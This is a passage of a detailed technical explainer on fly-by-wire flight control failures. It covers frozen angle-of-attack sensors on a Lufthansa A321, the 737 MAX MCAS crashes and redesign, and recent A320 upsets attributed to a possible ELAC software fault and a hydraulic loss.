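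The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and landed safely back in Perth. The FAA then issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring operators to replace the ADIRU's software. Such a directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth* quotes the directive.

### Two frozen sensors against a correct one

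On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321, a longer version of the A320, left Bilbao for Munich in the rain with 109 passengers. Eight minutes after departure, angle-of-attack sensor 1 stopped moving at 4.2 degrees. Sensor 2 stopped a minute later at 4.6 degrees, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

Such readings are normal during a climb, so at first nothing looked wrong. But as an aircraft gains speed, it needs a smaller angle of attack to produce the same lift. Suppose the true angle had fallen to 2 degrees by the end of the climb:

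| | Sensor 1 (frozen) | Sensor 2 (frozen) | Sensor 3 (correct) | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the sensors froze | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Near cruising altitude | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The frozen sensors still differed by only 0.4 degrees, while the working sensor was more than 2 degrees from the middle value, so a majority vote would reject the only working sensor.

An error of about 2 degrees was enough to cause a dive, because the angle at which envelope protection acts decreases as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. During the climb this threshold fell below the frozen readings, and the computers began to push the nose down. The aircraft gains speed in a dive, which lowers the threshold further, so the nose-down command continues. In the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back cannot stop it.

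According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend. The crew stopped the descent after about a minute, some 4,000 feet lower, but had to keep pulling the nose up.

They then exchanged messages with Lufthansa's maintenance staff. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that the crew first switched off the third air data unit. This had no effect, as would be expected if the computers were already ignoring its sensor. Twelve minutes later, the staff wrote that sensors 1 and 2 appeared to be frozen and suggested switching off unit 2. Doing so left the computers with one frozen sensor and one working sensor, which disagreed. The aircraft changed to alternate law, the nose-down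 command stopped, and the crew continued to Munich.

In December 2014, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) superseded it and required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors. Better sensors are less likely to freeze, but if two do, they can still outvote the third.

A similar failure had already contributed to a fatal accident in November 2008, seven weeks after Qantas Flight 72. Two angle-of-attack sensors froze on an A320 during a demonstration flight near Perpignan, France. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered them when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier. The crew later slowed down to demonstrate the stall protection, but it did not act because the frozen sensors still showed the small angle of normal flight. The aircraft stalled and crashed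 into the sea, killing all seven people on board. On the A321, the frozen readings were too high rather than too low, and they caused an unnecessary dive.

Airbus's engineers had identified the same scenario, two wrong sensors outvoting a correct one, for the A330 and calculated its probability at less than 10^-9 per hour. They had also considered it for the A320. But water and cold can reach both sensors on the same flight, so the two failures are not independent. The A320 family has had two known events in 328 million flight hours, a rate of about 6 × 10^-9 per hour, which is several times the calculated maximum for the A330. The true rate could be higher, since frozen sensors may thaw before anyone notices them.

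### Why correct computers can command a dive

Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements are right. Comparing redundant computers helps only with verification. On the A330, the requirements led every computer to accept the second spike. Different teams had written the software for the two sides of each computer, but from the same specification, so both versions contained the 1.2-second hold.

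Designers cannot simply forbid the nose-down command, because pushing the nose down at once would be the right response if the angle of attack really were 26 degrees. A pilot who kept pulling back in that case would make the stall worse. The protection has to act quickly and overrule the pilot to be useful in a real stall, which also makes it dangerous when there is no stall.

A better defence is to compare the reading with other kinds of data. In steady flight with the wings level, the aircraft's path through the air is roughly its nose attitude minus its angle of attack. Flight 72 had its nose about 2 degrees above the horizon. With an angle of attack of 26 degrees, it would have been descending at an angle of 24 degrees. At its speed of about 240 metres per second, it would have been losing

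240 × sin 24° ≈ 98 metres

of height every second, while two healthy ADIRUs showed that it was flying level. The ATSB mentions a comparison of this kind among the features that could have prevented the dives or made them less severe. It also warns that each added feature makes the software more complex and can introduce new errors, as the 1.2-second hold did.

The same check would have worked less well on the A321. An error of 2.2 degrees at a similar speed corresponds to a vertical movement of about 9 metres per second, which strong air currents over mountains can reach. The computers would have had to wait to see whether the difference lasted, while the aircraft was already descending.

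## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic control on one sensor

Only the spoilers on the Boeing 737 MAX are fly-by-wire. Cables connect the pilots' controls to hydraulic actuators on the elevators and ailerons. But the two flight control computers can move the stabiliser through an electric motor. The MAX added a new function that does this, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The rules on severity and single failures apply to MCAS just as they do to the computers of a 777.

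On Qantas Flight 72, the flight computers acted on a false angle of attack even though they compared three sensors. MCAS on the 737 MAX used one sensor at a time, without checking it against another. False readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engines help to lift the nose, so the control column feels lighter than the rules allow as the aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS then moves the stabiliser nose-down, so the pilot has to pull harder. FAA (2020) confirms that the MAX would not meet the handling requirements without MCAS.

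The original version worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, the computer moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, starting from its new position. A sensor stuck at a high value could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

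The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, so it was possible to compare their readings. But Gates (2019) explains in *Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* that since the 1980s the 737's automatic functions had used only one of its two computers on each flight, alternating between them. Boeing added MCAS to that arrangement.

### How one sensor passed the safety assessment

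Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigators. A "major" failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing classed the same activation as "hazardous" in a wider range of flight conditions, according to a Boeing document prepared for Congress.

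Neither class is catastrophic, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. The "major" class also meant that Boeing did not have to produce a fault tree, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings reproduced by AirInsight. A fault tree would have shown the failure of one sensor as a cut set with a single member. The Seattle Times reported that even a "hazardous" class should have ruled out relying on a single sensor. This is consistent with the limit for a hazardous condition, 10^-7 per hour, which a small vane that a bird or a ground vehicle can bend is unlikely to meet.

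Boeing based the class on what it expected pilots to do. They would notice the trim wheel turning or the column getting heavier, hold the nose up with the column, and use trim to remove the force. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and shut off its motor with two cutout switches, a procedure they knew from memory. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Gates reports that, under the guidelines, a pilot was expected to begin responding within one second in manual flight and three seconds on autopilot. According to the press investigation *The Four-Second Catastrophe*, Boeing assumed that pilots would always take the right action within four seconds.

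Boeing checked the assumptions in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several warnings at once would affect the pilots' response.

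MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing had designed it for higher speeds, but in March 2016 decided to extend it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect and must move further. The maximum movement rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an analysis by a former Boeing engineer, argues that the company continued to assume the smaller movement, which pilots could manage with the column alone. According to the NTSB, however, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the same hazard class.

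Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). This is correct if the pilot completely reverses each movement before the next begins. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 1.5, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of position after four rounds, further than MCAS could move it in one activation. When the board's own pilots flew the scenario in a simulator, keeping control took considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switches.

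The FAA was in a poor position to question any of this. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the agency received, Reuters reported. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked. The panel also described "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

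### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had calibrated the replacement wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker ran continuously and MCAS activated several times. The crew used the cutout switches, turned the power back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again. They turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. ThePrint reports that they needed several minutes and the help of a third pilot in the cockpit to find the right response.

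After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the fault. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one didn't have.

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. About two minutes later the flaps were up, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain trimmed it back up each time while the first officer worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabiliser, and their manuals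 did not mention MCAS.

The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter trim inputs. In the table, a lower stabiliser setting means more nose-down trim, and one unit is about one degree.

| Local time | Trim input | Stabiliser setting afterwards | Recorded pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30:54 | First officer takes control | 5.4 | |
| 6:31:00 | Automatic, 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
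| 6:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | Automatic, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | Automatic, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | Automatic, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 42 kg |

In less than a minute the stabiliser had moved about 5 degrees, twice the limit for one activation. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute when the recording ended at 6:31:54.

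### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The agency had looked at the flight from Denpasar and concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could deal with it.

On 10 March 2019, Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. He fully reversed the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

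The crew then used the cutout switches, as the directive instructed. This stopped MCAS, but on the MAX the switches cut all power to the stabiliser motor, so the pilots' electric trim stopped working too. On the 737 NG, a crew could switch off the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim. The pilots of Flight 302 had only the hand-turned wheel, which air pressure on the stabiliser can make very hard to move. The first officer said it was not working. Boeing later gave the FAA's advisory board figures showing that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds (23 kilograms) of force.

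About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric switches, which suggests they had restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

### Two sensors and a limited command

The FAA approved Boeing's redesign on 18 November 2020. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. On the accident flights, the sensors differed by about 21 and 59 degrees. The redesigned function is therefore fail-passive, which is enough here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

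When the sensors agree within 5.5 degrees, the software takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous output, much like the 777 voter in Jackson's patent. This reduces the effect of a reading that oscillates slightly. MCAS can still operate on one sensor if the electronics detect an electrical fault in the other and mark its data as invalid. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

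Boeing also limited the damage that a false activation can do:

- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and by no more than 2.5 degrees in total, even if the pilots trim in between.
- If repeated activations still occur, the software disables MCAS before the stabiliser moves so far that the pilots could not hold level flight with the column alone.

The sensor disagreement alert now works on every MAX. Boeing separated some of the stabiliser's wiring and revised the emergency procedures, and pilots must complete new training that includes a simulator session.

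### The bit-corruption tests of June 2019

Boeing's first version of the redesign compared the two sensors' readings but still relied on one computer per flight. A fault inside that computer could have moved the stabiliser even with both sensors working. In June 2019, three FAA pilots tested such faults in Boeing's simulator in Seattle. Gates gives the most detailed account, based partly on unnamed sources at the FAA and Boeing.

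The tests covered 33 scenarios in which engineers flipped five bits in a processor at once, from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1, and treated this as a single fault. In one scenario, they chose the bits to resemble the accidents, although MCAS itself never activated. One flipped bit made the computer act as if MCAS were active, which disabled a switch in the control column that normally stops the stabiliser when a pilot pulls the other way. Another drove the stabiliser nose-down, and the other three added complications.

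On the first run all three pilots recovered the aircraft with the runaway stabiliser procedure, but they thought the recovery took too long. They repeated the scenario, deliberately waiting before they responded, as an inattentive pilot might, and one of them lost the aircraft. According to one of Gates's sources, it was the pilot chosen to represent a typical airline captain.

Boeing had rated the fault "major", but The Air Current reported that the FAA rated it "catastrophic", two classes higher. The Air Current attributed the pilots' difficulty to a processor overwhelmed with data, but a source familiar with the tests told Gates that this was inaccurate.

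Two former Boeing engineers told Gates that five such bit changes at once were extraordinarily unlikely. A source added that this fault had never occurred in 200 million flight hours with the same computer on the 737 NG. That record puts a 95% upper bound on the fault's rate of about 1.5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 15 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The NG also has no MCAS bit to corrupt. One loss among three pilots is weak evidence about airline crews in general, since it is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. But the FAA did not need a precise rate, because the rule forbids any design in which a single fault could lead to a crash, however rare the fault is. The test showed that this fault could do so if the pilot responded late.

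Boeing chose to have the two computers check each other instead of adding a check between the processors inside one computer. Both now calculate the stabiliser command from the same data, so a difference between them indicates a computer fault, not a sensor fault. If one computer's output differs from the other's calculation for a total of one second, the other takes over and blocks that output. The stabiliser would move about 0.3 degrees in that time at MCAS's normal rate, and the pilots do not have to react.

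During flight tests, the comparison produced false alarms, a common problem with such checks. Small differences in the computers' input data turned on a warning light, and Boeing had to revise the software. The comparison also cannot detect a programming error that both computers share.

### The dispute over the causes

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), in their view Boeing set off the chain of events, but it would not have ended in disaster without the other factors. They told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect" (*Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, The Jakarta Post, 2019).

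Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named only MCAS as the probable cause, as Flightradar24 notes. Unusually, American and French investigators published separate comments. The NTSB published its comments because Ethiopia had left them out of the report (NTSB, 2022), and it later repeated its complaint that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). The FAA's advisory board saw signs that both crews lacked understanding of the trim system, possibly because of their airlines' training, but it called Boeing's estimate of how often crews would mishandle trim problems "optimistic".

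The design, together with a safety assessment that relied on pilots as the backup, explains the crashes better than the crews' training does. Better-trained crews might have saved both aircraft, and the crew flying from Denpasar did save theirs. But all three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. If a sensor fails in this way once in 100,000 flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 can respond wrongly if the resulting crashes are to be kept to one in a billion hours. Training can reduce mistakes, but hardly to that level in a cockpit full of conflicting warnings.

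Poor FAA oversight explains why nobody corrected Boeing's original safety analysis. Gates reports that the agency's technical staff felt pressure from their managers to approve it. A later government review, described in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, found that the FAA still lacked measurable data on human factors, which it would need to test assumptions about pilots.

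### The 2020 law and a third source of data

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls or change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature to a manufacturer's staff until the FAA itself has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. For significant design changes, the law calls for safety assessments that consider the effect on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. It also introduced penalties for managers who interfere with employees doing certification work for the FAA.

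European regulators wanted the angle-of-attack data improved further, and Boeing agreed to work on it. The result is a "synthetic" sensor, which estimates the angle from other measurements instead of using a third vane. The system can compare the two vanes with this estimate to work out which one is wrong. A similar comparison could have exposed the false readings on Qantas Flight 72.

Congress required the improvement in December 2022, when it exempted two new versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, from a requirement for more modern crew alerts. Airlines must add the enhanced system to the MAX aircraft they already fly, along with a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. They must do this within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

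## Two recent A320 upsets: the 2025 computer recall and the 2026 hydraulic loss

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from its pilots and lost only about 100 feet. A month later, Airbus told airlines to replace a flight control computer or change its software on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft before carrying any more passengers on them. On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320 stopped responding to its pilots for about four seconds after registering a loss of pressure in all three hydraulic systems.

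Investigators have not established the cause of either upset. They suspect that a computer gave a wrong command on the JetBlue flight. The computers on the Air India flight may have worked correctly, but they could not move the elevators or ailerons.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

Flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board, in smooth air and clear weather over the Gulf of Mexico. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account, republished on the independent website NTSB Reports. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

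The autopilot stayed on throughout. It corrected the pitch-down after four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice from BEA, the French accident investigation agency. BEA adds that the event "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". Each of the two ELACs is a command/monitor pair, and one controls the elevators while the other is ready to take over.

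Losing 100 feet in five seconds is no faster than an ordinary descent, so the injuries must have come from how abruptly the movement began and ended. Suppose the aircraft accelerated downward for half of 4.5 seconds and then slowed its descent just as hard for the other half. Since 100 feet is about 30 metres, the acceleration would have been

4 × 30 / 4.5² ≈ 6 metres per second squared,

or 0.6 g. People standing in the cabin would have felt 40% of their normal weight for about two seconds, and then 160%. The real movement was probably less even, with higher peaks.

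It is unclear whether the switchover caused the pitch-down or ended it. ELAC 2, which normally controls the elevators, recorded an uncommanded elevator movement, according to the Belgian solar research centre STCE's article *Single Event Upset*. If the computer's command side was wrong, its monitor side should have shut it off quickly, and the other ELAC should have taken over almost at once. Four to five seconds is long for such a handover, though the aircraft would have needed part of that time to respond.

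### The recall of 28 November

Thales, which makes the ELACs, examined both at its plant in Châtellerault, France, with NTSB investigators present. Airbus meanwhile tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real flight control computers and hydraulic parts. It ruled out every scenario it tried except a single event upset, STCE reports.

On 28 November Airbus sent an alert to airlines, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency airworthiness directives the same day. The alert and directives concerned version L104 of the ELAC B model. Before an aircraft's next flight, airlines had to replace each affected computer with one running the previous version, L103+, or modify it to run that version, but the aircraft could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done.

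The recall covered roughly half the A320 family fleet and led to delays and cancellations over the American Thanksgiving weekend. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 of them might have needed work. The agency estimated three hours of labour for each, at a cost of $255, and had no figure for parts.

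The directives described an ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. They warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the airframe beyond its strength. The FAA added that this could prevent continued safe flight and landing, which would make the failure condition catastrophic.

That explains why one event with minor injuries was enough for a recall. If all 6,000 aircraft had flown with L104 for a full year, at eight hours a day, they would have logged 17.5 million hours, and one upset in that time would suggest a rate of about 6 × 10^-8 per hour. At that rate, no more than about one upset in 60 could be severe enough to destroy the aircraft without exceeding the limit of 10^-9, and nobody could show that in November 2025. If L104 had been in service for less time, the estimated rate would be higher.

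Airlines that went back to L103+ got software with a longer record, but they also lost a safety protection. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, Airbus had designed the update they removed to protect against loss of control in flight.

Some reports described a software change and others a hardware change. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) noted that EASA had ordered airlines to "replace or modify" a computer rather than just reinstall a program. He wondered whether the L104 hardware was itself more sensitive to radiation.

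EASA's later *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation. It lists two kinds of L104 computer, only one of which accepts new software through a data connection. Mechanics could reload that kind on the aircraft, but presumably had to remove the other.

EASA issued this directive on 8 July 2026 to replace the emergency one. It still bans L104 in the affected aircraft configurations, but airlines are no longer limited to L103+ and may install any later ELAC that Airbus approves for the aircraft.

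### How often particles flip bits

Cosmic rays from outside the solar system constantly strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. Computers on an aircraft at cruising altitude have less air above them to absorb these particles than computers on the ground do. A single event upset occurs when one of these particles leaves enough charge in a memory cell to change the stored bit.

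During a strong solar storm in November 2025, radiation experts cited by STCE estimated that upsets in aircraft memory could reach around 60 per hour per gigabyte. The radiation dose at flight altitude was then nearly ten times normal. If upsets rise in proportion to the dose, the ordinary rate is about 6 per hour per gigabyte. An ELAC with one megabyte of memory, a figure chosen only for illustration, would then have an upset about once in 170 flight hours. For 6,000 aircraft with two ELACs each, flying eight hours a day, the total would be

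6,000 × 2 × 8 × 0.006 ≈ 580 upsets a day.

This estimate could be far off, because chips differ widely in their sensitivity. But even if it is 100 times too high, the fleet has several upsets a day. Nearly all of them must be harmless, either because the affected bit was not in use or because some protection worked.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, takes a similar view. He suspects that upsets happen quite often at cruising altitude and that most aircraft systems tolerate them well. He was surprised that one disturbed a flight so soon after the release of new software.

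### Protecting a computer against a flipped bit

Satellite builders often use chips hardened against radiation. These are bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary chips and use more power, so airliners don't use them. Airliners typically have error-correcting memory instead, which stores extra bits that are used to find and correct errors.

Suppose the memory holds the four data bits 1, 0, 1, 1. It also stores three check bits, each covering three of the data bits. A check bit is 1 if the number of ones in its group is odd, and 0 if it is even. A particle now flips the third data bit to 0:

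| Check bit | Data bits covered | Stored value | Value recalculated after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 2nd, 4th | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1st, 3rd, 4th | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2nd, 3rd, 4th | 0 | 1 |

B and C no longer match, but A still does. Only the third data bit is in both B and C but not in A, so the memory flips it back. Two flips in the same group of seven bits would make this simple code change the wrong bit.

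Error-correcting memory also does not protect the processor's registers, and often not its cache, where the processor keeps the values it is working on. Daniels therefore regards redundant computing as the main protection, because a particle upsets only one processor and a comparison with the others exposes the error.

Programmers can add another layer of protection. In the early 2000s Daniels worked on the software for the A380's landing gear. The system was already redundant, but EASA also required protection in the program itself. The developers kept three copies of every critical value, one with each bit reversed, so 0101 would be stored as 0101, 0101 and 1010. When one copy was corrupted, the program restored it from the other two. The reversed copy helps against a fault that sets a whole area of memory to zeros, because three identical copies would still agree after such a fault and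 the program would miss the error.

Guidance published with DO-178C lists further precautions, such as repeating calculations, regularly rewriting the computer's settings, and avoiding tests for exact equality. For example, a program might count upward and stop when the counter equals 100. If a particle flips one bit and changes 99 to 227, the counter skips 100 and the program keeps counting. A test for "100 or more" would stop the program.

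A new program can make the same hardware more vulnerable. Ladkin suggests that L104 might contain an action that L103+ lacked, triggered by stored data that a particle could corrupt. For example, if a single stored bit triggers a nose-down command, flipping that bit moves the elevators, but an older program without this function has no such bit.

### Solar radiation or a cosmic ray

A solar storm probably did not upset the JetBlue flight, although many readers thought one had after Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Solar flares can send out bursts of energetic protons, but no such event was in progress on 30 October. STCE considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause.

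On 11 November, 12 days after the flight, a solar eruption raised radiation at flight altitude to its highest level in almost 20 years. Detectors on the ground also registered the increase, which had happened only 76 times since the 1940s.

Airbus had not yet issued its alert, so the aircraft with L104 were still flying. The directives mention no second upset, but the storm was a weaker test than it sounds. If a third of the 6,000 aircraft were in the air and radiation stayed at ten times normal for five hours, they received as much radiation as in

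2,000 × 5 × 10 = 100,000

ordinary flight hours. The fleet accumulates that many in about two days.

The source of the particle matters for safety. If only solar storms were dangerous, airlines could fly lower or stay on the ground during the few that occur each year. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so every flight with vulnerable software would be at risk.

It is also uncertain which particles cause most of the bit flips. Ladkin traced the usual answer, neutrons, through a chain of citations to one experiment with a memory chip in a neutron beam. Far more bits had flipped in one direction than in the other, and he thought an uncharged particle should not cause that imbalance. His objection is weak, since neutrons act indirectly by knocking charged fragments out of atoms in the chip, and a memory cell that holds a charge can be easier to upset than an empty one. Ladkin also warns that he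 was writing from memory about work done decades earlier.

Nobody has direct evidence that a particle struck the JetBlue aircraft. A flipped bit normally leaves no trace once the computer overwrites it. Airbus reached its explanation by ruling out others, a method that works only if the list of possible causes is complete. The ATSB also considered a particle strike in its three-year investigation of Qantas Flight 72, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

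### Whether L104 lacked a cross-check

A particle strike would explain how the error began, but not why it reached the elevators. An upset in the command side of an ELAC should have made the two sides disagree. Daniels offers the guess that L104 introduced new functions that the other side did not check, and that the program lacked adequate protection for their data, such as storing it in three copies.

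His guess fits Airbus's decision to treat a return to the old software as a sufficient remedy. It could also explain why the wrong movement lasted for seconds. But the comparison between the two sides may have worked as intended, and the elevator may have moved because of a flaw in how one ELAC handed over to the other. The BEA's remark about a switchover fits either explanation, and Airbus has not published how L104 differs from L103+.

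The NTSB has cited only a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. It also sent other components from the aircraft to their manufacturers. It later brought in the German investigators, with Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German maker of inertial sensors, as their technical adviser. The NTSB has not explained why it involved them, so it remains possible that bad sensor data contributed. The investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026, and EASA still described the ELAC malfunction as only a possible factor in its July directive.

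### Air India Flight 2379

The Air India A320 was flying from Phuket to Delhi with 145 people on board. It was cruising at 36,000 feet with the seat belt signs off, and neither the crew nor air traffic control reported bad weather. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), which has the same initials as the British agency, described the upset a month later in its *Preliminary Report* (2026).

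Airbus had already sent Air India an initial analysis of the flight data. The New Indian Express' *AI's Phuket-Delhi flight lost controls for four seconds after multiple hydraulic failures* (2026) quotes its timings, which differ from those of the investigators. All times are UTC:

| Event | AAIB | Airbus, in The New Indian Express |
|---|---|---|
| First hydraulic system lost | 04:02:43 (green) | just before 04:02:44 |
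| Other two systems lost | 04:02:47 | 04:02:45 |
| Autopilot disconnected | 04:02:48 | |
| Stall warning began | 04:02:51 | |
| Systems recovered | blue at about 04:02:52, the others a few seconds later | all three at 04:02:51 |

The three losses occurred within two seconds of each other according to Airbus's analysis, and within four according to the AAIB's. The AAIB gives the times at which the flight control system detected each loss, and Airbus may have used other recorded signals.

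According to *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the pilots had no use of the elevators or ailerons for about four seconds. The nose rose, and the co-pilot pushed his sidestick fully forward with "no direct response" from the control surfaces. The surfaces moved during this time without any command from the pilots, according to Raj's *Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge* (2026). The aircraft climbed 372 feet above its assigned altitude, then fell to 292 feet below it. The captain took over, the hydraulic systems recovered, and the controls worked normally again.

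Twenty passengers and four cabin crew needed medical help, and four of the 24 had serious injuries. Ceiling panels had cracked along much of the cabin, and a toilet had come loose from the floor. Airbus found that the forces on the aircraft had exceeded its specified limits and asked for a structural inspection. Air India first attributed the event to turbulence but later dropped that description.

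The captain tested positive for drugs, and the investigators' only interim recommendation concerns drug use by pilots. Nothing links the test result to the hydraulic systems, and the co-pilot was flying when they failed.

### Lost pressure or a false indication

The A320's three hydraulic systems do not share fluid, and each has its own reservoir and main pump. The left engine drives the green system's pump, the right engine drives the yellow one's, and an electric motor drives the blue one's. Independent failures of all three at the same time are practically impossible. If each system fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the rate at which all three would fail within the same four seconds (0.0011 hours) is about

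3 × (10^-5)³ × 0.0011² ≈ 4 × 10^-21 per hour.

Some common cause must therefore have affected either the pressure itself or the signals that report it.

Each hydraulic system has one transmitter that measures the pressure and two switches that only show whether it is too low. Airbus attributed the aircraft's behaviour to a loss of hydraulic pressure. In its analysis, at least two switches showed low pressure, and this led to the loss of the actuators. But if the switches were wrong, the computers could have stopped using actuators that still had full pressure, and the pilots would have noticed much the same effect.

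Airbus treated both possibilities as open. It asked Air India to test the hydraulic systems and the sensors and switches that monitor them, to remove some sensors for inspection, and possibly to check the wiring. It also asked what hydraulic maintenance the aircraft had received in the past month, since a mechanic who repeats a mistake on several systems can cause them to fail together. The AAIB has collected hydraulic parts and fluid samples for testing.

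The published evidence does not settle the question:

- The quick recovery makes a large leak unlikely, because lost fluid would not return within seconds. A brief electrical fault affecting the switches would fit better, but so might a temporary loss of real pressure.
- The aircraft recorded low fluid levels in the yellow and blue reservoirs, which might suggest a real hydraulic problem. However, the violent movement could have shifted the fluid and caused these warnings afterwards.
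- The uncommanded movement of the surfaces fits a loss of pressure, but an actuator that a computer has put on standby also lets its surface move.

The preliminary report does not give the transmitters' readings, which would help most in judging whether the low pressure was real. If they stayed near the normal 3,000 pounds per square inch while the switches showed low pressure, the indication was probably false.

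The aircraft had a known defect in its power transfer unit, which lets the green or yellow system pressurise the other without exchanging fluid. The rules allowed it to fly with the defect, and it had done so since 28 July. The defect left the aircraft with one less source of backup pressure, but the unit has no connection to the blue system, so the defect alone cannot explain why all three systems failed.

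Outlook Business's *Air India A320 issued stall warning as hydraulics failed injuring 24* says the investigators issued their report on 4 September and reclassified the event from a serious incident to an accident. They have not named a cause.

### A faulty computer and a loss of power

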